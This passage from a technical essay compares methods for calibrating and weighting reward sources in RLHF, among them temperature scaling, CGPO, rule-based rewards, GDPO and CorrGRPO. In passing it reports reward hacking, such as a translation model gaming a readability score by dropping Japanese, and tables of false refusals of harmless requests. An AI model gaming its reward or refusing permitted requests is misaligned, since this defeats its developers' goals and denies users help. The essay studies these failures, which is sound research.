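| Accuracy with large $\mu$ | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |

The large values added 1.6 points of accuracy on the clearest pairs but only 0.4 points overall.

The term also widens the source's scale. A pair with margin $d$ now has the loss that an ordinary pair would have at $d - \mu$, so the model must add $\mu$ points to the margin to reach the same loss. When annotators disagree, the effect is smaller but still large. Suppose a fraction $p$ of them prefer the first response and all of them give their choice the same rating. The average loss is

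$$-p \log \sigma(d-\mu) - (1-p)\log \sigma(-d-\mu)$$

and setting its derivative to zero gives

$$(1-p)\,e^{2d} - (2p-1)\,e^{\mu}\,e^{d} - p = 0$$

For the refusal that 90% of annotators preferred, the best-fitting margin is 2.20 without the margin term, 3.10 with $\mu = 1$ and 5.08 with $\mu = 3$. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a margin of 5.08 implies that 99.4% of people would prefer the refusal. If annotators rated their choice of wedding toast "negligibly better", $\mu$ would be 0 and the toasts' margin would stay at 0.62. With $\mu = 3$ for the refusal, the ratio of its margin to the toasts' margin would rise from 3.5 to 8.2.

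Touvron and colleagues observed this widening. The margin term pushed scores towards two extremes, and the larger margins pushed them further. They warned that algorithms such as PPO can be sensitive to such changes and recommended more work on reward calibration.

The same annotator rating may also describe a clearer difference between responses in one category of data than in another. Among pairs rated "significantly better", Llama 2's safety reward model scored the preferred response higher 94.3% of the time on safety data, while the helpfulness reward model did so 80.7% of the time on helpfulness data.

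*Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025) criticizes the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss for treating every pair alike, however different the two responses are. But adapting the loss to each pair does not always widen the gap between scores. In *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained the same small network with five losses. The ordinary loss gave an average margin of 1.49 and an accuracy of 74.6%, while APLOT, which adapts the margin to each pair, gave 1.27 and 73.7%.

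Smaller changes in training also affected the margins. Three runs with the ordinary loss that differed only in random seed had average margins from 1.45 to 1.57. Replacing hard labels with probabilities between 0.9 and 1 shrank the margins by 10% to 18% and changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. A developer who checks only accuracy would miss these changes in scale.

### Fitting a temperature after training

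*Temperature scaling* corrects the scale of a finished source by dividing its margins by a positive number $T$. To calibrate each category separately, the developer collects $n$ held-out comparisons in category $k$ and chooses

$$T_k = \arg\min_{T>0}\; -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\!\left(\frac{r(x_i,y_i^+) - r(x_i,y_i^-)}{T}\right)$$

Dividing every score in the category by $T_k$ doesn't change the order of the responses, so accuracy stays the same. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (2025) notes this for classifiers.

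Suppose every held-out pair of toasts has a margin of 2, which predicts an 88% win rate, but the higher-scoring toast wins only 70% of the time. The corrected margin should satisfy

$$\sigma(2/T) = 0.70, \qquad \frac{2}{T} = \log\frac{0.70}{0.30} = 0.85$$

so $T = 2.36$, and the developer multiplies the scores by about 0.42. With 100 comparisons the standard error of this factor is 0.11, and with 1,000 it is 0.03.

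The developer also needs comparisons for the harmful requests. Suppose that when two replies differ by 0.2 on the safety classifier's scale, annotators prefer the higher-scoring one 90% of the time. The corrected margin is 2.20, so the developer multiplies the classifier's scores by 2.20/0.2 = 11. In the running example, the within-prompt spread rises from 0.1 to 1.10 for safety and falls from 2.0 to 0.85 for the other reward source. Safety's estimated effective weight rises from 4.8% to 56%.

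Unlike division by a standard deviation, temperature scaling accounts for how reliable a source is. If a source's scores are noisy, its higher-scoring responses win comparisons less often, and the fitted temperature shrinks its margins. But disagreement among people has the same effect, and the fit can't separate the two. If tastes in toasts vary widely, even a perfect helpfulness model gets smaller margins.

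A single temperature matches predicted and observed wins only on average, and pairs with larger margins count more in that average. If the higher-scored response also won 70% of the time in pairs with a margin of 1, those pairs would need a factor of 0.85 instead of 0.42, and no single $T$ would fit both. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes a more flexible method, isotonic regression, which fits a step function from reward scores to observed win rates that can have any shape as long as it never decreases.

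This flexibility causes a problem if the developer applies the curve to margins. The corrected margin between responses A and C should equal the margin between A and B plus the margin between B and C, after both are corrected. Among increasing functions of the margin, only multiplication by a constant always satisfies this. With any other curve, the developer has to compare every response with the same fixed response to get a single consistent score for each.

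To check the fit, developers often sort new comparisons into bins by predicted probability. They then compute the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between predicted and observed win rates, weighted by bin size. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* warns against always using the probability that the annotators' chosen response wins. The observed win rate would then be 100% in every bin, so only a model that was certain and right about every pair would appear calibrated. Developers can avoid this problem by using the probability that the higher-scoring response wins.

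*WildReward* (2026) reports an error of 2.76% for its reward model. Its developers fitted $\sigma(a \times \text{margin} + b)$ on half of a benchmark's pairs and tested the fit on the other half. The factor $a$ corresponds to $1/T$, but the offset $b$ cannot carry over to a reward, because swapping the two responses should turn a probability of $p$ into $1-p$, which requires $b = 0$.

A reward model can also learn temperatures during training. *Labels have Human Values* (2026) proposes a Bradley–Terry model with a learned temperature for each group of annotators' values, which resembles one temperature per category. But that model's scores depend on both the group and the text, so people's choices cannot determine both a group's temperature and the scale of its scores.

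The training algorithm determines whether margin calibration affects the policy. GRPO and per-category normalization cancel any constant factor applied to a category's rewards, so they undo the correction. Pooled whitening, Dr. GRPO and PPO without such normalization preserve the ratio between the categories' reward scales set by calibration.

### Comparing each response with a reference answer

Developers can also calibrate during policy training, by scoring each response relative to another answer to the same prompt. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, sampled up to five answers per prompt from the starting model and subtracted their mean score from the reward:

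$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} r\big(x, y_j^{\text{base}}\big)$$

This removes the arbitrary amount $C(x)$ from a reward model's scores. It does not change any margin, so the spreads in the running example would still be 0.1 and 2.0.

They trained Llama 7B with PPO, and GPT-4 and human annotators judged the results on 100 harmlessness prompts and 100 helpfulness prompts. On harmlessness, the new method beat ordinary PPO 32.4% of the time and lost 14.7%. On helpfulness, the paper reports 58% wins and 35% losses in one place and 48% and 29.5% in another, for what appears to be the same comparison. More reference answers generally helped. On helpfulness, the win rate exceeded the loss rate by 2.9 percentage points with one reference answer per prompt and by 18.5 with five.

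PPO's value function can in principle learn the same offset for each prompt, so the gain may come from having a less noisy baseline from the start. Shen and colleagues also changed the scale. They stopped dividing rewards by a running standard deviation, because it kept growing and shrank the rewards. They then multiplied the new reward by

$$\lambda = \frac{\text{running mean of } r}{\text{running mean of } r'}$$

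This factor depends on the source's zero point, which the subtraction was supposed to remove. If raw scores average 3.0 and responses score 0.5 above their references, $\lambda$ is 6. Adding 10 to every score raises $\lambda$ to 26 without improving any response. With several sources, each source's zero point would therefore affect its weight.

Xu, Helenowski and colleagues (2024), in *The Perfect Blend*, turned the comparison into a probability. Their method, Constrained Generative Policy Optimization (CGPO), has three versions, two of which use a single reference answer $\bar y$ and the *calibrated reward*

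$$R_{\text{calib}}(x,y) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,\bar y)\big)$$

PAR, the squashing function that Fu and colleagues later tested, has the same form. The reference can be a good answer from the existing training data or one the starting model writes before the run. Xu and colleagues say the reward estimates the chance of beating the reference, so its values are comparable across prompts. They add that it stays between 0 and 1, so a response with an extreme raw score can't dominate the update.

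CGPO applies the formula to raw scores, so the estimate is wrong when the margins are miscalibrated. If a margin of 2 wins 70% of comparisons, the calibrated reward is still 88%. The formula also leaves most of the mismatch between the two prompts. With reference scores of 3 and 0.8, the two toasts get rewards of 0.12 and 0.88, while the two replies about a neighbour's lock get 0.475 and 0.525. The gap between the toasts is still 15 times the gap between the lock replies. If the developer first multiplies the toast and lock scores by 0.42 and 11 respectively, the toasts get 0.30 and 0.70 and the lock replies get 0.25 and 0.75.

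The quality of the reference also affects the weight. If the reference is an expert's toast that scores 7, the toasts that scored 1 and 5 get 0.002 and 0.12, and the gap between them falls from 0.76 to 0.12. A category with expert references would therefore have less influence early in training than one whose references came from the starting model. The log-sigmoid transform avoids this because it stays steep below the reference.

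CGPO also treats each kind of prompt separately. Xu and colleagues divided their prompts into general chat, instruction following, mathematics and code, engagement, and harmful requests. One helpfulness reward model served the first three, and the other two each had their own. Each task also had its own judges, limit on KL divergence and number of responses per prompt. In the policy-gradient version of CGPO, a response that fails any of its task's judges gets a reward of zero. The code computes a gradient $\tilde g_l$ for each task and updates the policy with

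$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \sum_l \rho_l\, \tilde g_l$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. The developers choose the task weights $\rho_l$ in advance, so the calibrated reward does not settle how much each task should count.

The table shows how often the trained models gave unsafe answers to adversarial prompts and refused harmless ones.

| Training | Unsafe answers | False refusals |
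|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3% | 12% |
| CGPO, policy gradient | 5% | 4% |
| CGPO, training on the best response | 2% | 12% |
| CGPO, training on best and worst responses | 1% | 24% |

These differences can't be attributed to calibration. The PPO run used one reward model for everything and no judges. The version of CGPO that trains on best and worst responses picks them by raw scores instead of the calibrated reward, but it also has a different loss from the other two. Xu and colleagues did not test the policy-gradient version with raw scores in place of the calibrated reward. When they removed the judges from that version, its scores on two programming benchmarks fell sharply after 180 steps, much as PPO's had. The calibrated reward alone therefore did not prevent reward hacking.

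### Fitting rule scores to a reward model

Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, calibrated one source against another at OpenAI. They started with a reward model that annotators had trained for helpfulness alone. For safety, a language model estimated the probability of simple statements about a response, such as that it contains an apology or criticizes the user. The total reward adds a weighted sum of these probabilities, $\phi_i$, to the reward model's score:

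$$R_{\text{tot}}(x,y) = R_{\text{rm}}(x,y) + \sum_i w_i\, \phi_i(x,y)$$

They fitted the weights on about 6,700 prompts with four synthetic responses each. For a request that the model should refuse, these were an ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and a response with the forbidden content. The fit minimizes a hinge loss averaged over pairs in which $y^+$ should rank above $y^-$:

$$\max\big(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{tot}}(x,y^-) - R_{\text{tot}}(x,y^+)\big)$$

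The loss for a pair is zero once the better response leads by one point in total, so fitting does not widen the margin beyond that. Suppose the helpfulness model gives a dangerous answer 4 and a refusal 1. The refusal's rule-based score must be at least 4 points higher than the dangerous answer's. If a new helpfulness model doubled both scores, refitting would raise this to 7. The weights therefore adapt to the reward model's scale. The fit takes a few minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per category were enough for a low error rate.

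The loss ensures that responses are scored in the right order, but not that the gaps between their scores are the right size. A flawed refusal must score at least one point below the ideal one, and a dangerous answer at least one point below the flawed refusal. Because both minimum gaps are the same, they do not reflect how much worse the dangerous answer is.

Human evaluators compared the resulting model with two others on 353 prompts:

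| Training | Responses without unsafe content | Harmless requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Human safety data added | 100.0% | 84.7% |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The rules removed more than half of the unsafe responses and increased over-refusals by about one point. Human safety data removed all of them but made the model refuse far more harmless requests.

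Mu and colleagues tested the effect of the weights more directly on a smaller model. They replaced the fitted weights with hand-set values, from 1 for an ideal response to −1 for forbidden content, and then multiplied those values by 10.

| Reward on safety-related prompts | Without unsafe content | Harmless requests not refused | Ideal refusal style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted weights | 94.5% | 93.7% | 76.7% |
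| Hand-set weights | 96.2% | 90.3% | 2.9% |
| Hand-set weights × 10 | 98.6% | 87.7% | 67.5% |
| Rule score without the reward model | 94.1% | 91.3% | 74.4% |

The paper's appendix appears to swap the headings of the first two results columns, since its text says that hand-set weights lead to more refusals and can lead to higher safety. Multiplying the weights by 10 raised safety by 2.4 points and over-refusals by 2.6, although the second difference is close to the noise. In the last row, only the rules scored the safety-related prompts, which makes it a case of routing. It did slightly worse than the sum on both measures, but those differences are within the noise.

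### Equal odds and unequal stakes

After calibration, equal margins mean that people prefer one response to the other equally often, but not that the choices matter equally. Suppose 88% of annotators prefer one wedding toast to another, and 88% prefer a refusal to instructions for making a nerve agent. Both margins are 2, so a reward based on them gives as much credit for the better toast as for the refusal. Near-unanimous preferences about trivial matters, such as a spelling mistake, get even larger margins.

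A developer who thinks safety matters more must therefore multiply the calibrated safety scores by a further factor. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026), which tested its safety model's calibration, shows that developers can still choose this factor freely. Multiplying the model's safety log-odds by different constants produced a range of trade-offs between safety and helpfulness.

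### Calibration on new responses

Calibration can also fail as the policy changes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* warns that the distribution of rewards shifts during reinforcement learning, which invalidates a mapping fitted on earlier checkpoints. Suppose the policy learns to write toasts that exploit the helpfulness model's quirks, so that a margin of 2 now wins 55% of comparisons instead of 70%. The correct factor falls from 0.42 to 0.10, so using the old one makes the margins about four times too large.

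Touvron and colleagues kept Llama 2's reward models up to date by collecting new comparisons every week, using responses from the latest models. They gathered 1.4 million in all, and the share of near-ties rose as the models improved. Refitting a temperature takes much less data, since 1,000 new comparisons per category are enough for a fairly precise estimate. However, a temperature cannot change the order of responses, so if the policy produces bad toasts that outscore good ones, the developer has to retrain or replace the reward model.

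## Choosing the weights on purpose

In the running example, safety's effective weight was 4.8% with raw scores, 50% after dividing scores by each category's within-prompt spread, and 56% after margin calibration. None of these figures came from a judgement about how much safety should matter. The developer still has to make that judgement, even if only by accepting the weight a normalization method produces.

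### The argument for equal scales

Many developers would settle on equal scales. The reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. The raw scale of a reward source is arbitrary. It depends on choices such as the strength of the regularization, or whether a failed check scores 0 or −1.
2. Arbitrary facts should not set a model's priorities.
3. Therefore every category should have the same scale.

The first two statements support the narrower conclusion that developers should not take their weights from the raw scales. They don't establish which weights to use instead. Someone with one bill in yen and another in dollars should not compare the printed numbers, but that doesn't mean they should pay the same amount on both.

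Equal scale is itself a choice of weights. With per-category normalization by $\sigma_k$ and a chosen weight $\lambda_k$ for each category, the policy follows the gradient of

$$\sum_k \frac{w_k \lambda_k}{\sigma_k}\, J_k(\theta)$$

Any set of positive weights on the average scores $J_k$ corresponds to some choice of $\lambda_k$, and equal scale means every $\lambda_k$ is 1. In *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026) similarly show that when rewards are normalized within each prompt, a reward's effective weight is its stated weight divided by its spread on that prompt.

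Putting the two sources on an equal scale, with divisors of 0.1 for safety and 2.0 for helpfulness, makes a gain of 0.01 in the average safety score worth as much as a gain of 0.2 in the average helpfulness score. If both sources are well calibrated, the safety gain means one fewer unsafe response per hundred harmful requests. The helpfulness gain, if it applies to every ordinary request, means that people prefer the new response to the old one 55% of the time. Some people would accept this trade-off and others would find it appalling, and the argument above supports neither view.

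The rate also changes as the policy learns, even if nobody decides to value safety differently. When the average safety score reaches 0.98 and the spread falls to 0.012, one fewer unsafe response per hundred is worth 1.67 helpfulness points, or an 84% win rate.

Equal scale is still a sensible starting point for a developer with no view about priorities, because it doesn't depend on the sources' units. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) recommends it when the objectives are meant to be equally important and scale mismatch is the main problem. The paper warns against it when priorities differ, as with safety and style, or when some reward models are more reliable than others.

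### When the spread means something

Reward spreads can differ even when the units are the same. Suppose mathematics and programming prompts both use a check that scores 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. If the policy solves each mathematics problem 50% of the time and each programming problem 98% of the time, the standard deviations of the rewards are 0.5 and 0.14. The unit in both categories is one correct answer, and the smaller spread in programming reflects how little is left to gain there. Equalizing the scales would make an extra correct program count 3.6 times as much as an extra correct mathematics answer.

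The spread of a source's scores could also reflect the stakes. If a source estimated in dollars the harm a response would do, its scores would vary widely on requests about nerve agents and hardly at all on requests for wedding toasts. Dividing by the spread would erase that difference, which the developer built the source to capture. The safety classifier in the running example doesn't measure harm this way.

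A third possibility is that spread says something about reliability. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, tested this with ten safety rules, such as one against stereotyping people by race or gender. They had a language model rate both responses in about 70,000 pairs against every rule, and checked how often each rule gave the higher rating to the response that people preferred. They also calculated the entropy of each rule's ratings,

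$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v$$

where $p_v$ is the share of responses with rating $v$. Entropy is zero if every response gets the same rating, and highest if all the ratings are equally common.

Rules with higher entropy agreed with people less often. The correlation between entropy and accuracy was −0.84 on one dataset, −0.96 on another and −0.93 on the two combined. Li, Chen and colleagues therefore made each rule's weight proportional to $e^{-H/2}$, where $H$ is the rule's entropy, so a rule with 1 more unit of entropy gets 61% as much weight. On the safety tasks in RewardBench, a reward model with these weights chose the better response 88.5% of the time, against 85.5% with equal weights. Most of the gain came from one group of questions that a model should decline to answer, where accuracy rose from 79.4% to 91.9%. With a different base model, overall accuracy rose from 77.7% to 83.1%.

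Ratings with higher entropy can have a smaller standard deviation. Ratings split evenly between 0 and 1 have an entropy of 0.69 and a standard deviation of 0.5, while ratings spread evenly over 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1 have an entropy of 2.40 and a standard deviation of 0.32. The measurements also cover the whole dataset, so they include differences between prompts. A rule could use every rating equally often, which gives maximum entropy, and still put every pair in the right order. The theorem in *ENCORE* doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that a rule with maximum entropy cannot tell better responses from worse ones.

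These cases show that equal scale can be the wrong choice, but raw scores aren't a good alternative. They give more weight to sources whose scores vary more, and among Yan and colleagues' reward models, the one with the widest spread was the least accurate. A developer who knows something about stakes or reliability can set $\lambda_k$ directly to reflect it, using held-out comparisons to estimate reliability.

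### Equal say

Philosophers face a similar problem when they compare utilities between people. Someone's preferences fix their utility function only up to a shift and a change of scale, so preferences alone can't show who cares more about an outcome. The same problem arises when someone is unsure which moral theory is true and wants to compare how much is at stake under each. In *Statistical Normalization Methods in Interpersonal and Intertheoretic Comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) argue for giving every utility function the same variance, because they think this comes closest to giving each person or theory an equal say.

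That reason is much weaker for reward sources, because a safety classifier has no claim to equal influence, as people affected by a decision may have. Weighing moral theories is a better model for training because it separates normalization from weighting. Someone who thinks one theory is more likely to be true can first equalize the variances and then give that theory more weight.

### Setting the weights and checking them

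In training, this means normalizing first and then applying a stated weight:

$$A_i = \lambda_k\, \frac{r_i - m(x)}{\sigma_k}$$

Multiplication by the weights must come after any normalization by prompt or category, which would otherwise cancel the weights, but it can come before division by a batch-wide standard deviation.

If $\sigma_k$ is the root mean square of the within-prompt spreads, the estimated effective weight of category $k$ is $w_k\lambda_k / \sum_j w_j\lambda_j$. A developer who wants category $k$ to have a share $T_k$ should therefore choose $\lambda_k$ in proportion to $T_k/w_k$. Suppose 10% of the prompts are harmful requests and the developer wants safety to supply 30% of the push. The ratio of the safety weight to the helpfulness weight should be

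$$\frac{0.3/0.1}{0.7/0.9} = 3.86$$

The result is only an estimate, because equal advantages can still produce gradients of very different lengths, as Wu and colleagues found. To find the actual shares, the developer can compute each category's gradient separately at intervals during the run. Let $h_k$ be category $k$'s contribution to the gradient, including its weight and its share of the prompts, and let $h$ be the sum over categories. One measure of its share is the length of $h_k$ divided by the sum of all the lengths. Another takes direction into account:

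$$P_k = \frac{h_k \cdot h}{\|h\|^2}$$

These values add up to 1. A negative value means that a small step along $h$ would make category $k$ worse.

The two measures can differ a great deal. Suppose the safety contribution has length 1, the helpfulness contribution has length 3, and the cosine of the angle between them is −0.2, so they conflict slightly. Safety has 25% of the total length, but

$$P_{\text{safety}} = \frac{1 - 0.6}{1 + 9 - 1.2} = 4.5\%$$

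If the cosine is −0.4, the value falls to −2.6%, and training makes the policy less safe even though a quarter of the push is for safety. Under Adam, the developer should replace $h$ in the numerator with the actual change in the parameters and divide by the total over all categories. Noise inflates these products if both vectors are estimated from the same responses, so it is better to use separate samples.

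### Several scores for one response

Many prompts have more than one reward. A response to a mathematics problem might get one score for the answer and another for staying within a length limit. The usual method adds the scores and then applies GRPO's normalization to the total. The alternative normalizes each score among the responses to the prompt and then adds the results:

$$\text{sum first:}\;\; \frac{\sum_k \lambda_k (r_{k,i} - m_k)}{\mathrm{std}\big(\sum_k \lambda_k r_k\big)} \qquad\qquad \text{normalize first:}\;\; \sum_k \lambda_k\, \frac{r_{k,i} - m_k}{s_k}$$

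Here $r_{k,i}$ is response $i$'s score from reward $k$, and $m_k$ and $s_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of that reward's scores across the responses to the prompt.

GRPO removes differences in scale between prompts, but if rewards are summed before normalizing, the differences in scale between rewards remain. Ichihara and colleagues prove that the correlation between a reward and the resulting advantage depends on the reward's standard deviation. For uncorrelated rewards, this correlation equals the reward's standard deviation divided by that of the total. If the safety and helpfulness sources in the running example gave the same responses uncorrelated scores with standard deviations of 0.1 and 2.0, the advantage would have a correlation of 0.05 with safety and 0.999 with helpfulness. Their method, MO-GRPO, normalizes each reward before summing, which would make both correlations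 0.71.

The MO-GRPO paper tests the method on translation from English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. The readability scores varied more, and a Llama model trained with GRPO learned to raise them by avoiding difficult Japanese words, until it sometimes stopped writing Japanese. One output that was a paraphrase in English scored 0.99 for readability. In comparisons with the original model's translations, a judge preferred the GRPO-trained model's 35.6% of the time and the MO-GRPO-trained model's 68.8% of the time.

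In translation into Chinese, 68.7% of the GRPO-trained Llama model's outputs were not in Chinese, against 5.6% for MO-GRPO. Adding a large penalty for using the wrong language closed most of the gap between the two methods. The figures fell to 1.2% and 0.6%, and the win rates were 71.5% for GRPO and 74.0% for MO-GRPO. Using fixed means and standard deviations from an older dataset also prevented the problem, which suggests that a reasonable scale matters more than recalculating it for every prompt. On general instructions, where a length reward conflicted with a preference model that scored long answers higher, MO-GRPO barely changed either score. Ichihara and colleagues regard that as the right outcome, but it also means that training achieved little.

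### GDPO's example and results

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives a different argument for normalizing first, which applies even when all the rewards run from 0 to 1. Suppose the policy writes two responses to a prompt, two checks score each one, and the first response fails both. The table shows the advantages when the second response passes one check or both.

| Second response | Total scores | GRPO | GDPO |
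|---|---|---|---|
| Passes one check | 0 and 1 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
| Passes both checks | 0 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −1.41 and 1.41 |

GRPO gives the same advantages in both cases because it divides by the standard deviation of the total reward. GDPO normalizes the advantage for each check separately and then adds them, so passing both checks gives twice the advantage of passing one. It then normalizes over the whole batch, which keeps the ratio between the two cases. Runs without this step occasionally failed to converge.

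Removing GRPO's division also separates the two cases, with advantages of ±0.5 and ±1. Liu, Dong and colleagues reply that in larger groups this produces far fewer distinct advantages than GDPO does. But the number of distinct values is a weak measure of quality, since random noise would increase it too. Contrary to what they say, GDPO with equal weights gives zero advantages when three responses score 1, 1 and 0 on one check and 0, 0 and 1 on the other, because the second set of normalized scores is the exact negative of the first and the two cancel.

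Their experiments provide better evidence. They trained models to call software tools, solve mathematics problems within 4,000 tokens, and write programs.

| Task and model | Measure | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use, Qwen2.5 1.5B | Accuracy | 17.9% | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| | Correct format | 4.7% | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| AIME mathematics, DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | Accuracy | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
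| | Over the length limit | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| CodeContests, DeepSeek-R1 7B | Tests passed | 47.3% | 63.2% | 65.8% |
| | Over the length limit | 83.0% | 14.2% | 14.3% |

The tool-use figures are averages over five runs. GRPO without the division did worse on this task, with 29.3% accuracy and no correctly formatted outputs. Correctness scores ran from −3 to 3 and format scores from 0 to 1, so without the division, outputs in a group that differed only in format would have had small advantages. This may explain the failure.

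GDPO's lead was less consistent elsewhere. On the AIME competition problems, it beat GRPO with all three models but left each one less accurate than before training. On several easier mathematics tests, GRPO did as well or slightly better. When the programming task had a third reward, for code that runs without errors, the two methods passed about the same share of tests, though GDPO produced fewer bugs and fewer overlong answers.

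Other groups have had mixed results with GDPO. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) trained an image generator with a preference model and a checklist of 0-or-1 items. Training on either reward alone lowered the other, while GDPO raised both. *What Broke & Why* (2026) tried four versions of GDPO on five rewards, and none matched its earlier method, a single sum in which the secondary rewards counted only for correct answers. The TRL training library offers GDPO as an option, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) shows a configuration that weights correctness at 1.0 and format at 0.5.

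### Correlated rewards and the meaning of a weight

Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, keep the sum and change only the number that divides it. They give an example with four responses and three rewards. The first two rewards have a correlation of 0.98, while the third has a much larger scale and a correlation of only 0.11 with each of them. The third reward supplies 91.1% of the variance of the total, so GRPO's divisor depends almost entirely on it. CorrGRPO divides instead by the square root of the sum of all the correlations between rewards, counting each reward's correlation with itself as 1:

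$$A_i = \frac{\sum_k (r_{k,i} - m_k)}{\sqrt{\sum_k \sum_l \rho_{kl}}}$$

They reply to GDPO that this method keeps the relative weights the developer prescribed. In their programming task, passing all the tests counts for 0.60 and correct formatting for 0.05. If a developer multiplies the scores by these weights before training, GDPO's normalization cancels them. Applying them after normalization, as GDPO is designed to do, makes them weights on standard deviations instead of points, which is a loss for a developer who chose the points carefully.

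But if the scales are arbitrary, CorrGRPO preserves the mismatch. For any one prompt, its advantages are GRPO's multiplied by a positive number, so the gradient points in the same direction. Ichihara and colleagues' formulas give the following correlations between each reward and the advantage in the three-reward example:

| Method | First reward | Second reward | Third reward |
|---|---|---|---|
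| GRPO or CorrGRPO | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.98 |
| MO-GRPO or GDPO with equal weights | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.53 |

When a prompt has only one reward, CorrGRPO's divisor is 1 and the method is the same as Dr. GRPO without its change to length normalization. With routing, safety's effective weight in the running example would return to 1/21.

A 7-billion-parameter model trained with CorrGRPO solved 24.1% of a set of LeetCode problems, compared with 16.2% for GDPO and 15.8% for GRPO. The coding comparison does not include Dr. GRPO, so the gain could come from removing the division by the standard deviation rather than from using the correlations.

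The second row of the table shows a weakness of normalizing first. The first two rewards measure nearly the same thing, so it is effectively counted twice and outweighs the third reward. Olaleye and colleagues try to correct this by transforming the normalized rewards into uncorrelated components before applying the weights, keeping each component as close as possible to its original reward.

This can give a reward a negative effective weight. With two rewards weighted $a$ and $b$, it happens to the one with the smaller weight when their correlation exceeds $2ab/(a^2+b^2)$. For weights of 1.0 and 0.3, the threshold is 0.55, and at a correlation of 0.98 the weights on the normalized rewards become 2.94 and −2.01. In a mathematics run with nearly identical rewards for accuracy and format, the format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13. On tool use with three rewards, the method raised the training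 reward by 3.8% compared with GDPO but had slightly lower accuracy on held-out tasks.

A developer has to decide what a weight applies to. A weight of 0.3 on brevity could apply to the raw score, the normalized score, or the part of the score that doesn't overlap with correctness, and each choice can lead to a different policy.

### Easy rewards and conditional rewards

Even a clearly defined weight may have little effect when one objective is much easier than another. In the mathematics experiments, a model can satisfy the length limit by stopping early, but it may not be able to get the answer right. The 1.5-billion-parameter model reached a nearly perfect length score within about 100 steps under both algorithms, and its accuracy dropped during those steps.

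Liu, Dong and colleagues then lowered the weight on length for the 7-billion-parameter model. Cutting it from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of AIME answers over the limit by at most 1.3 percentage points, and only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference.

Normalization partly explains why GRPO responded so little to the length weight. If every response to a hard problem is wrong, the rewards differ only because of length. The weight then multiplies both the deviations and the standard deviation that divides them, so it cancels, and the push towards shorter answers is as strong at a weight of 0.25 as at 1. GDPO applies its weights after normalizing, so this cancellation doesn't explain why it also responded so little.

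Their solution is a *conditional reward*, which makes the easy reward depend on the hard one:

$$\tilde r_{\text{length}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the answer is correct and within the limit} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Without the condition, a short wrong answer and a long correct one both score a total of 1. With it, the short wrong answer scores 0, the long correct one scores 1, and a short correct one scores 2, so no wrong answer can match a correct one. A group of wrong answers also doesn't train the model to be brief. The table shows the 7-billion-parameter model's results on AIME.

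| Length reward | Algorithm | Accuracy | Over the length limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| Unconditional | GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| Unconditional | GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Conditional | GRPO | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| Conditional | GDPO | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Making the reward conditional raised accuracy under both algorithms but also produced more long answers. Only GDPO with the conditional reward ended with higher accuracy than the starting model. The weights also began to work as intended, with the share of long answers rising steadily as the weight on the conditional reward was lowered from 1.0 to 0.25.

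The condition can be something other than correctness, such as length. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) trained models to caption images with rewards for accuracy, completeness and good writing. A model can raise completeness by writing too much and accuracy by writing too little, so the writing score counted only if the caption's length was within a set range relative to a reference caption.

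Conditional rewards increase the correlation between rewards, because every reward that depends on correctness is zero when the answer is wrong. In Olaleye and colleagues' tool-use runs, which used such conditions, the overlap between rewards accounted for 34% of the variance of the normalized sum with two rewards and 57% with four. Correctness therefore counts for more than its stated weight. Another drawback is that the easy reward provides almost no training signal while the policy almost never meets the condition.

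A developer applying the method to safety might give a response its helpfulness score if it passes a safety check and zero otherwise. But a reward model's scores can be negative, so an unsafe response with a reward of zero could beat a safe one that scored −3. Mapping the helpfulness scores to positive values first, for example with a sigmoid, prevents this.

Under a condition of this kind, no amount of helpfulness can make up for an unsafe answer. A developer who would tolerate some rate of unsafe answers, but can't say how much helpfulness each one is worth, can set a limit on that rate and let the weight on safety adjust during training.

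## What has been observed about helpfulness and harmlessness

When a request sounds dangerous, a chat model can wrongly answer it or wrongly refuse it. If the safety reward outweighs the helpfulness reward, training should make the model refuse more harmless requests and answer fewer harmful ones. The reverse should happen if the helpfulness reward outweighs the safety reward.

### The predicted trade-off

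A simple model puts numbers on this. Suppose a policy refuses every request whose suspiciousness, $u$, exceeds a threshold. For harmless requests, $u$ follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For harmful requests, the curve has the same width and a mean of 3. Refusing a harmful request instead of answering it raises the safety score by $\Delta_s$, and refusing a harmless one lowers the helpfulness score by $\Delta_h$. With prompt shares $w_s$ and $w_h$, refusing requests of suspiciousness $u$ raises the average score when

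$$w_s\,\Delta_s\, f_s(u) > w_h\,\Delta_h\, f_h(u)$$

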